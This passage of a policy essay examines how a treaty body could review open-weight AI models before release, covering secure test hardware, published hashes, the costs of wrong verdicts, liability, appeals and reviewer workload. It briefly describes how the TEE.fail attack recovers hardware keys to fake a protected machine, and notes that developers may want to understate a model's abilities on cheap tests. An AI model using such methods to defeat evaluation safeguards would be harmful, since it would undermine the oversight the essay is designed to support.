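5. The agreed scores leave the machine, together with a hash of the weights for comparison with any published files. The program deletes everything else.

The reviewers never hold the model's weights, the developer never sees the test questions, and the company running the data centre sees neither. Several governments could contribute secret questions to the same test without showing them to one another, provided they trusted each other to write fair ones.

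This protection depends on keeping the key in the second step secret. A spy who extracted it could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, and both sides would then send their secrets to the spy. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against governments with large resources. In October 2025, American researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted the traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered such keys from Intel and AMD systems. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the country hosting a review would have.

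Governments may also distrust the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia is an American company, so Chinese officials might suspect that American intelligence had a copy of the keys or a hidden way in. American officials would have similar doubts about a chip from Huawei. Even if unfounded, either suspicion could stop a government from handing over a model.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For a release review, guards and cameras from both sides could watch the machine from the moment it arrived. They also describe a separate security processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A data centre that both sides trusted would also help, but they say this would be hard to achieve.

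A slow internet connection would be a cheaper precaution against theft. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need more than six years at 10 kilobytes per second, which is still fast enough to send well over a thousand words of text every second. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting connections, but to stop groups of chips from joining a large training run. A slow connection would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the guards would still have to search people.

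Sealed testing is less accurate because reviewers who see only a score of zero cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability, refused to answer or gave its answers in the wrong format. They would want to read the answers, but these might include working instructions for an attack, and a rival with enough of the model's answers could use them to train its own model by distillation.

One compromise would let a few named testers read a sample of the answers inside the guarded building and take no copies out. Scher and Thiergart mention another possibility, which is to have an AI system that both sides trust carry out the evaluation. It could read every answer and pass on only agreed kinds of conclusions. The two governments would have to agree on which system to use, which may be as hard as agreeing on a chip. For now, a review that includes careful fine-tuning and troubleshooting will probably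 need people who can work directly with the model, so rules on staff and premises would matter more than the hardware.

### Secret verdicts and published reasons

The review body could announce only whether a model had passed. This would keep the test questions secret and reveal nothing about how to misuse the model. But a developer whose model was refused could not answer objections it had not seen, and outsiders could not tell whether the model was refused because it was dangerous or because a powerful government disliked it. The American order against Anthropic in June left outsiders with the same doubt.

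The body needs to explain refusals more than clearances, because outsiders can check clearances themselves. But the details of refusals are also the most dangerous to publish. Even a short notice that a model had failed its biology tests would show thieves that its weights were worth stealing. Hiding the refusal altogether would rarely work, because customers would notice if an announced model's weights were not released.

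Different readers could receive different amounts of detail. The public could learn which area caused the refusal, the danger level, the model's score and how hard the testers had tried. This is enough to show whether the body treats similar models alike, without telling anyone how to make a weapon. The developer could also see details such as the kinds of task its model completed, to help it try to remove the ability. A small panel from several countries, independent of the original testers, could see everything.

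Even when reviewers clear a model for release, they should withhold the data they used to fine-tune it, because that data could help an attacker get the most out of the weights. They should still publish how much fine-tuning they did.

Some findings become safe to publish later. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser during testing, the reviewers should tell the browser's maker first. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A 30-day review would end long before that, so its first public report would have to leave the flaw out. Other findings, such as a method for making a virus more dangerous, might have to stay secret permanently.

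The review body could use hashes to make this secrecy easier to trust. On the day of a verdict, it could add random characters to its full confidential report, so that nobody could confirm a guess about the contents, and publish the hash. If the panel or a court later read the report, they could check that nobody had rewritten it to justify the decision. The body could also publish a hash of its test questions and danger levels before it received a model, and release the questions once it stopped using them. Anyone could then confirm that the reviewers had not changed the test to fail a particular company. A biased test could still pass this check, so testers from rival countries would have to approve the questions before the body published their hash.

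## Wrong verdicts and who pays for them

Even careful reviewers would reach some wrong verdicts, because testers can overlook an ability or misjudge how much it would help an attacker. Reviewers could clear a dangerous model for publication, or block or delay a safe one.

The two errors harm different people. The victims of a false clearance could live anywhere, including in countries that never joined the treaty, and many would never have used the model. After a false refusal, the developer loses the time and money it put into the model. A false refusal also hurts would-be users, such as a hospital that cannot send patient records to a hosted service, or programmers who wanted to check their own software for flaws. The developer will complain about a refusal, but most of these users will never know that they missed a model they could have used.

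### When the risk is high enough to refuse

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the loss if a dangerous model is published, and B the loss if a safe one is blocked. Publishing the model then has an expected loss of p × H, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. The review body should refuse the model when

p > B / (B + H).

If H is 99 times B, the body should refuse any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If H is only nine times B, the threshold is 10 per cent. Reviewers need to agree on the ratio between the two losses, but they do not need to put a price on either.

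A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), similarly defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. The ratio would vary from model to model. H is high for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but lower if existing public models could do the same damage. B is low if users can switch to a safe open model of similar ability.

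The formula treats both choices as final, but only a refusal can be reversed. This favours waiting when more testing would be informative. Suppose H is 99 times B and reviewers put the chance of danger at 0.5 per cent. The formula favours publishing at once, with an expected loss of about 0.5B. Another month of testing might catch 90 per cent of dangerous models while wrongly stopping 10 per cent of safe ones. That would cut the expected loss to about 0.15B, so the month is worthwhile if the loss from the delay itself is less than about 0.35B. A month in a queue would cause the same delay without reducing the risk.

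Governments could still limit the damage after a false clearance. MacCarthy points out that people usually download open weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon. Governments can order those companies to stop providing a model, he notes. Such an order would keep most businesses from using a dangerous model, but it would do little to stop an attacker who already had a copy.

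MIRI's *Re: NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a submission to the US Commerce Department, objects to this kind of trade-off. It argues that governments should not let developers impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented. A treaty would provide some consent through the governments that signed it, but none from people in other countries. MIRI also doubts that testers can rule out a dangerous ability. If MIRI is right, p might never fall below the line for a capable model, and the rule would amount to a ban.

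### An example with 200 models

Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and the reviewers' test is right 90 per cent of the time for dangerous and safe models alike. The reviewers catch 9 dangerous models, miss 1, and wrongly stop 19 of the 190 safe models. Only 9 of their 28 refusals, or 32 per cent, are correct, because safe models so outnumber dangerous ones that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

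A refusal can be sensible even when it is probably wrong. If H is 99 times B, the body should refuse any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. A model that fails the test has a 32 per cent chance, so the body should refuse it. A model that passes has a 0.6 per cent chance, so the body can clear it. If the test were slightly worse, and right only 80 per cent of the time, 1.3 per cent of the models that passed would be dangerous, and the body would do better to refuse all 200.

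The table compares the expected losses from several policies, using the 90 per cent test. The last two rows add a second test that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Assuming independence is optimistic, because testers who use similar methods tend to miss the same things.

| Policy | False clearances | False refusals | Total loss if H = 9B | Total loss if H = 99B |
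|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 10 | 0 | 90B | 990B |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 190 | 190B | 190B |
| Refuse models that fail one test | 1 | 19 | 28B | 118B |
| Refuse only models that fail both tests | 1.9 | 1.9 | 19B | 190B |
| Refuse models that fail either test | 0.1 | 36.1 | 37B | 46B |

If a dangerous release does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the best policy here is to refuse any model that fails either test, although this stops about 36 safe models. If it does only nine times as much harm, it is best to refuse only models that fail both. The Parties would therefore have to agree roughly how the two harms compare before the body could settle its procedure.

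### Evidence from drug approval

Researchers have studied both kinds of error in drug approval for decades. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates what risk of approving an ineffective drug would minimise the expected harm to patients, for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. The usual trial design accepts a 2.5 per cent risk. The paper puts the best figure at 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which few patients survive, 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer. It adds that the usual limits came from quality control in manufacturing.

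A review body could likewise set different error limits for biology and for cyberattacks. But a dying patient who takes an unproven drug accepts the risk in the hope of benefiting, while the people an attacker would harm with an open model are often not the ones who benefit from it. The model's benefits therefore do less to justify the risk.

Faster drug review seems to have saved more years of life than it lost. A 1992 American law made drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return had to meet targets for review times. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took no more than about 56,000. They deliberately overestimated the losses by attributing every later safety withdrawal to the law and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped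 nobody.

However, regulators are not always too cautious. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared medical devices in the United States and the European Union. They estimated that American testing requirements were about right and that the EU would have gained from more testing.

The case for speed also depends on what regulators can do after approval. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that of 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, about a third later had a significant safety problem. The FDA issued 61 of its strongest label warnings and 59 safety announcements, but only three drugs were withdrawn. Some cancer drugs reach patients early through accelerated approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found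 that 36 of 52 such drugs had later safety actions, typically about two years after approval, and that two were withdrawn for safety reasons. Doctors can prescribe a drug more carefully after a new warning, but a warning about an open model could show attackers which one to download. The savings that Philipson and colleagues found would therefore probably be smaller for open models.

Drug companies can also recover from a refusal. Of the 302 wholly new drugs first submitted to the FDA between 2000 and 2012, the agency approved half at the first attempt and another 71 after companies resubmitted them, with a median delay of 435 days. A drug is usually still valuable after 14 months, but an AI model may be obsolete by then, which would make the refusal permanent in practice.

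### How blame affects reviewers

Regulators have a personal reason to fear approving a harmful product more than holding back a useful one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the agency, contrasts two children. Reporters interview the parents of the child who falls ill from a drug the FDA approved, but the parents of the child who dies for lack of a drug the FDA has held back may never learn that the drug exists.

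Henry Miller, a former FDA official, has described how his team reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because he worried about how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

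That is one critic's anecdote, and the wider evidence is mixed. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 studies that had measured such influences, and ten of those looked mainly at the speed of decisions. Two studies found that when the FDA disagreed with its outside advisers, it was usually more cautious than they were. A later study found that the FDA approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended. Pressure can also favour approval. In 2016, a senior official who worried that a refusal could threaten the manufacturer's finances overruled the agency's reviewers and approved a drug for a muscle disease.

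Errors may also depend on company size. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) presents a theoretical model in which regulators are more likely to approve bad products from large firms and reject good ones from small firms when companies test briefly before submitting. Larger firms can afford more tests, so a regulator may learn less from a small firm's decision to stop early. If AI reviewers relied heavily on developers' own tests, small open-weight developers could likewise be more likely to have good models rejected.

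Reviewers of open models would have even more reason to be cautious than drug regulators, because they could not correct a false clearance. To keep that caution in proportion, the review body could measure both false clearances and false refusals. It could occasionally give its testers models whose abilities other experts already knew, without telling them which models these were. Some would be harmless and others dangerous, so the results would show how often the testers made each mistake. The body could also retest refused models after a year and publish how many now seemed safe. The testers' managers would then have figures for false refusals as well as for the failures that reach the news.

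### Who is responsible for a false clearance

A victim would probably seek compensation from the developer first. Under ordinary law, a victim usually has to show that a product was defective or its maker careless, and that this caused the harm. With an open model, the causal chain from the developer to the victim may include both whoever fine-tuned the weights and the attacker. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that policymakers clarify how tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, applies to people who modify others' models. This would help a victim only if the people who modified the model could be found and could afford to pay.

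The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would make the original developer pay without proof of carelessness. Its model bill, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. For five years, anyone who released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable disasters caused by the model or its derivatives. But the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, 100 times MIRI's cap. The FRONTIER Act has the same threshold, so neither would apply to a new model that the treaty allowed.

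Under international law, a government is responsible for breaking its own treaty obligations, for instance by letting a developer skip the review, but not automatically for what a private company does. Space law goes further. A 1972 convention requires a country that launches a satellite to pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. A Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. A treaty could make each government similarly liable for its developers' open models, which would give governments a reason to check submissions carefully. But tracing a cyberattack to a particular model would be much harder than identifying the wreckage of a satellite.

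The review body would probably be immune from lawsuits. Governments usually give international organisations immunity so that no single country's courts can control them. In 2010, for example, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' compensation claims, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because it was immune. In 2016 the UN apologised and announced a $400 million plan to help, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

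An organisation that is immune from suit can still be responsible under international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the principles in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under these articles, an organisation that breaks an international obligation must stop the breach and make full reparation for the injury. The articles are not a binding treaty, although courts may treat parts of them as customary law. They also do not create a court where victims could bring a claim.

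If reviewers followed every agreed step but reached a wrong verdict because they missed an ability, the body would probably have met its treaty obligations. The treaty would therefore need to define those obligations precisely, for example by requiring the body to fine-tune every model before clearing it and to exclude anyone with a financial interest in the result from the review. It would also have to specify whether governments must cover what the body owes, because the articles do not make states liable merely for being members.

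The FRONTIER Act would give private evaluators similar protection. Nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. But the government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. The listed grounds for revocation do not include being too strict, so the penalty would make evaluators more cautious.

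### Should clearance protect the developer?

Some lawmakers want to offer developers a safe harbour, meaning legal protection in return for meeting set conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of advanced models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. OpenAI supports the bill, but critics call it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land. OpenAI testified that it would prefer a federal framework to a patchwork of state laws, according to Quartz (2026).

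Other proposals protect developers in different ways:

| Proposal | What the developer must do | What protection it gets |
|---|---|---|
| State bills backed by the non-profit Fathom | Obtain voluntary certification from outside testers | Some legal immunity |
| RISE Act, a US Senate bill of 2025 | Publish the model's test methods, limitations and main instructions | Immunity from civil suits over the model's errors |
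| *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* | Join a private oversight scheme | Immunity from tort claims over users' misuse |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Find a problem through an audit, disclose it promptly and correct it | Lower penalties, or immunity in some cases |

Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the Fathom bills, which include California's SB 813. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act* is aimed at products used by professionals, and VentureBeat summarises its disclosure rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) fits open-weight models most closely, because their main danger is misuse by others. It also offers weaker forms of protection, such as one that ends when property damage reaches $500 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would exclude some serious cases and cases of bad faith.

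Limiting developers' liability would give them a reason to cooperate with a review. It would also answer their fair complaint that they cannot control what strangers do with an open model for years after its release. Without a limit, the only companies willing to publish weights might be those rich enough to risk a huge claim and those with nothing to lose.

But if clearance gave the developer full immunity and the treaty protected the review body, the victims of a false clearance could sue neither. The developer would also have less reason to look for dangers the reviewers had missed, even though it knows the model better than they do. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory vetting but warns that a finding of safety is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

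In the United States, official approval protects some manufacturers from lawsuits more than others. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits over its design. A year later it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's FDA-approved warning label. The rulings differed partly because Congress had expressly limited such lawsuits for devices but not for prescription drugs.

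Limited protection seems better suited to open weights. Courts could presume that a developer with clearance took reasonable care, but let a victim rebut this by showing that the developer hid test results or ignored a known danger. The private-governance framework includes such a rebuttable presumption as an alternative to full immunity. Every Party would need to adopt the same rule, or victims would sue in whichever country gave developers the least protection.

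Governments could also reward developers without weakening victims' rights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would exempt American companies from competition law so they could work together against theft and distillation. In return, the companies would have to release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations.

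### Appeals

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to show the developer all the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. Once the order was final, the developer could challenge it in court, though the suspension would normally continue in the meantime.

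Most of this would suit a review body, except that the secretary who issued the order would also judge the first appeal. Under a treaty, that appeal could go to the independent panel that may read the full confidential report. The bill's time limits would also need changing. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it on fresh evidence. The government can suspend a closed model again if the first suspension lapses too soon, but once a refusal of open weights lapsed, the developer could publish them permanently. A treaty could instead require the body to reconsider every refusal by a fixed date, while the weights stayed private.

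Badly designed appeals could make the body's verdicts worse. Suppose the body retests every refused model in the 200-model example and clears those that pass. False refusals fall from 19 to about two, but false clearances almost double. If H is 99 times B, the total loss rises from 118B to 190B, no better than refusing everything. The panel should therefore weigh both results together, because a model that fails one test and passes the other still has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous.

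Developers will appeal only against refusals, so if only developers could appeal, mistaken clearances would go uncorrected. A Party should therefore be able to challenge a clearance it thinks is wrong. The treaty could require a wait of, say, seven days between clearance and publication, and the challenger would have to present evidence within that time. Without the evidence requirement, a government could use challenges to delay a rival's models.

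### Compensation and insurance

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers include no compensation for a developer whose model turns out to be safe. Under MIRI's cap, refunding the computing cost of training would be fairly cheap. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the largest permitted training run costs about $540,000, so refunding all 19 wrongly refused developers in the example would cost about $10 million at most. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and lost profits, which could be much larger. The money should come from a separate fund, because reviewers who had to pay from their own budget would have a reason to clear doubtful models.

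The body would rarely know which of its refusals to approve a release were wrong. It could pay developers whose models later passed a more thorough test, but it should not pay when a model became acceptable only because defences had improved. Nobody could sensibly compensate everyone who might have used a refused model.

Compensation for a false clearance would be far more expensive. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, explains the judgment-proof problem: a company ignores any liability beyond its assets because it could never pay it. Suppose a developer with $10 million publishes a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $10,000, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. This is one of the better arguments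 for reviewing models before release instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive, because an insurer would charge more for a riskier model. Insurers have little experience pricing this kind of risk, though the review body's test results would help. A policy would also have to last for years after release, while people found new uses for the weights.

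*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends limiting the liability of developers who have safety certification, following the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American nuclear law. Under that law, each nuclear plant operator buys private insurance, and all operators share the cost of a larger accident up to a fixed total, now about $16 billion. The arrangement works partly because operators are large companies with valuable plants. Many developers of small open models could not contribute much to such a pool.

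Another option is a compensation fund like the American one for vaccine injuries. Since 1988, that fund has paid people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A small tax on each dose pays for it, and most claimants must go to the fund before they can sue. Open weights are free to download, so there is no sale to tax. The review body could charge developers for clearance instead, but even $1 million for each of the 172 models cleared in the example would raise only $172 million, so governments would have to pay for most of the damage from a billion-dollar attack.

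## Which models must be submitted and whether reviewers can keep up

The review body's workload would depend mainly on which models the treaty required developers to submit. Reviewers would receive thousands of models a day if the rule covered every set of weights that anyone uploads, but they might receive one a week if it covered only the strongest new models.

Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for open models, counted more than 2 million public models there in 2025. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or by roughly 2,500 a day. About 86 per cent of the models have fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5 per cent account for more than 99 per cent of all downloads.

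Many of these uploads are derivative models, which people make by modifying or combining published weights. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Google's models had 82,506. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is about twice as high. The company told Fortune (2026) that its more than 460 open models had over 300,000 derivatives. The totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) includes a model only if its uploader names the parent model and more than five people or programs have downloaded it, and it excludes copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer.

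Original models are far fewer. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent open language models released between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and March 2026, or about 450 a year. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) uses a stricter, more subjective standard and lists 15 notable releases in 29 days of June and July, including a small speech model. Only a few models a month come close to the frontier. Park's *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* counts four from Chinese companies between 27 July and 25 August 2026.

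| What developers would have to submit | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Every model uploaded to Hugging Face | 2,500 a day |
| Every derivative of Qwen | 180–210 a day |
| Every prominent open language model | 450 a year |
| Notable open releases, at the rate of June and July 2026 | 190 a year |
| Leading Chinese open models | Four in 30 days in summer 2026 |

Counts by training compute are less complete. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 above 10^24 at about the same time. That leaves roughly 225 to 275 models between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, the upper part of the range that MIRI's cap would permit. Developers released those models over several years, and many are closed. Epoch AI also found 33 models above 10^25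 FLOP, including open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. No known count gives the number of open models released each year at each level of compute.

Past counts are also a poor guide to what would happen under a cap, because developers who now train larger models would probably train models just below the limit instead. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $54,000, which a university department could afford.

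In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with more crossing that threshold each year. If the threshold instead rose with the largest training run to date, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The number would stay steady because the biggest developers keep training larger models, which raises the threshold and leaves other developers' models below it. Under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, the biggest developers could not keep raising the threshold. A threshold at a tenth of the largest lawful run would stay at 10^23 FLOP, and the number of models above it would keep growing.

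### Choosing a trigger

Training compute is the easiest trigger to fit into MIRI's draft, because developers would already have to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP. Without a declaration, outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute. When Epoch AI did this from benchmark scores for models whose true figure it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but Epoch AI's estimate was 4.6 × 10^24. Inspectors would have to check declarations at the data centre, and most research on how to do so concerns bigger projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, for example, considers uses of thousands of chips for several months, which is far more computing than MIRI's cap would allow.

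A compute trigger also misses distilled models and small models built for one dangerous subject. Protein models, for example, learn from protein sequences instead of text. The AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous sequences from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. A treaty could set a lower threshold for such models, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did for its reporting rules. Its threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10^26 for others.

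Reviewers could instead use the number of parameters, which anyone can read from the published files. This would make violations easy to spot, but size is only loosely related to ability. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A developer with 10^24 FLOP could train a model of 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, or one of 7 billion parameters on 24 trillion. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model has only 8 billion parameters but took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, most of what MIRI's cap would allow.

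Small models are also the most used. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Özcan and colleagues noted a roughly 400-fold difference in size among the ten most downloaded text models, and argued that models so different should not face the same rules. A parameter rule would also have to define which parameters count, since DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion but uses only 37 billion for each token.

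A quick test of every model would measure ability directly, so it could catch a distilled or specialised model that the other two triggers missed. But the developer of a dangerous model would want a low score, and even an honest test can be too cheap to find much. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's advice that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A short test also covers only the attacks its designers thought of. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A test of only the ability to find new flaws would miss this.

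The last option is to exempt small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies its heaviest requirements only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. That threshold suits a law about training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Under MIRI's cap, the largest lawful run would cost about $540,000 in computing, so a company with 20 employees could build a model as strong as any rival's. Large companies could also release models through small subsidiaries.

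Combining several criteria would leave fewer gaps than using one. Developers could submit every open model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, any biological model above a lower limit, and any model distilled from a stronger one. An automated test could cover other models above 10^22 FLOP, which developers would already be declaring. Companies that kept their weights private would not have to submit anything. The rule would still miss undeclared distillations and harmful models trained on a few chips, so reviewers would have to look for those among models already online.

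### How many teams it would take

If this rule brings in 60 models a year for full review, and each review takes one team six weeks, the work comes to 360 team-weeks a year. Eight teams working 46 weeks a year supply 368 team-weeks, which seems just enough.

It would not be enough in practice. Models arrive irregularly, some reviews run long, and teams that are busy 98 per cent of the time have almost no slack to catch up. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before a review starts as

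W = P × s / (c − a),

where P is the chance that every team is busy when a model arrives, s is the average length of a review, c is the number of teams and a is the average number at work. Here a is 360 / 46, or about 7.8. With eight teams the bottom of the fraction is less than 0.2, which makes the wait very long.

| Teams | Time spent busy | Chance that a new model must wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
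| 8 | 98% | 93% | 32 weeks |
| 9 | 87% | 60% | 3 weeks |
| 10 | 78% | 37% | 1 week |
| 12 | 65% | 12% | About a day |

These figures assume that models arrive at random and that review times vary widely. If every review took exactly six weeks, the waits would be about half as long. The 32-week average would also take years to build up. Still, adding a ninth team shortens waits far more than adding a twelfth, and a government that cut a ten-team body to eight to save money would bring it close to a standstill.

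A six-week review by one team would exceed the 30 days in the American framework. Two teams working together might finish most reviews in three weeks. With ten teams working in pairs, the average time from submission to verdict, including the wait, would be about 31 days. With twelve teams, it would be about 24. Many reviews would take longer than the average, so a strict 30-day limit would require even more teams.

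If submissions doubled to 120 a year, ten teams could finish only about 77. After one year, 43 models would be waiting, and a developer who joined the queue then would wait nearly seven months. Bringing the average wait back to about a week would take 18 teams, slightly less than double the original ten, because a larger group copes better when submissions happen to arrive close together.

Developers may also submit at the same time on purpose, because they don't want to launch a month after a rival. A body that expected five submissions a month could handle four leading models in 30 days, as Park counted in the summer, but would struggle with twelve in one week. If eight of the ten teams were already busy, the last of the twelve would wait about six weeks for its review to start. The review body could ease this by letting developers book a place when they declared a training run. The worst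 rush would probably come just before the treaty took effect, when developers could still publish without review.

### Staff and money

No existing institute completes sixty full reviews a year. DSIT (2026), the British ministry that runs AISI, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff. AISI evaluated its first 30 or so models in the two years from November 2023, according to the industry association techUK. That is about 15 a year, a quarter of the required number, and most of those tests did not include the fine-tuning that a review of an open model requires.

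The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million a year and has priority access to public supercomputers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. CAISI, its American counterpart, has a much smaller budget, which Sexton puts at $15 million. Sexton calls this too little to assess models systematically and urges Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

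At an illustrative $250,000 a year per tester for pay and overheads, ten teams of eight would cost $20 million a year, or about $333,000 per review. This may be far too low. Dividing AISI's whole budget by 15 models gives £4.4 million per model, although that overstates the cost of testing because AISI also does research and gives grants. Even at several times $20 million, the body would cost governments little compared with what the AI industry spends. Skilled testers would be harder to find than money, since AI companies compete for them and pay more.

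Developers could pay part of the cost of review through fees, as drug companies do in the United States. A flat fee would be hard for small developers to afford. At $333,000, it would be about six times the computing cost of a 10^23 FLOP model, and people who plan to give their model away would have to pay it. Many would stop publishing, which would shorten the queue but lose the benefits of open models. A fee that rose with the developer's revenue would be fairer, with governments covering the rest.

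The review body should collect the fees itself and assign the testers. Under American proposals for private verifiers, developers would pay the companies that check them, and Sexton warns that badly designed schemes could lead to approval without real scrutiny. The risk is greatest if developers can switch to a more lenient tester.

### Reducing the number of full reviews

Software could fine-tune every submission and run the standard tests before and after without supervision, leaving staff to examine models that came near a danger level or gave odd results. Since these automated tests tend to understate ability, the score that triggers a full review should be well below the danger level. The body should also fully review a random sample of the models that passed, to learn what the automated tests miss.

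Suppose screening takes half a team-week for each of the 60 models, including time to investigate errors, and half the models then need a full review. The total workload would fall from 360 team-weeks to 210. Six teams could handle that while working 76 per cent of the time, although a group this small would have more trouble with sudden increases in submissions.

The body could also exempt a model that was weaker than one it had already cleared. This exemption could not gradually raise the level of danger, as could a rule that allows each model to be slightly more capable than the last. If the earlier clearance was a mistake, the weaker model would usually add little to the harm already done. But the new model would have to be weaker in every dangerous subject, even after fine-tuning. The body would still have to test each model to see whether it qualified, so the exemption could shorten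 reviews but not replace them.

Reviewing models by family would save more work. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 family alone, in different sizes and versions. If these share training data and methods, reviewers could test the largest one fully and run quick checks on the rest, but they would need to look separately at any version with extra training in programming, biology or long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 shows the risk of defining a family too loosely. Epoch AI counts it as the same model as DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. That makes sense for counting large training runs, but R1 reasons much better than V3. If reviewers checked each large run only once, DeepSeek could have released R1 under V3's clearance.

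### Sharing the work between institutes

National institutes could do most of the testing if they used the same methods and accepted each other's results. Ten countries besides Britain have set up similar institutes, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Several of them, and independent testers in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Institutes that use the same software can run each other's tests without rewriting them.

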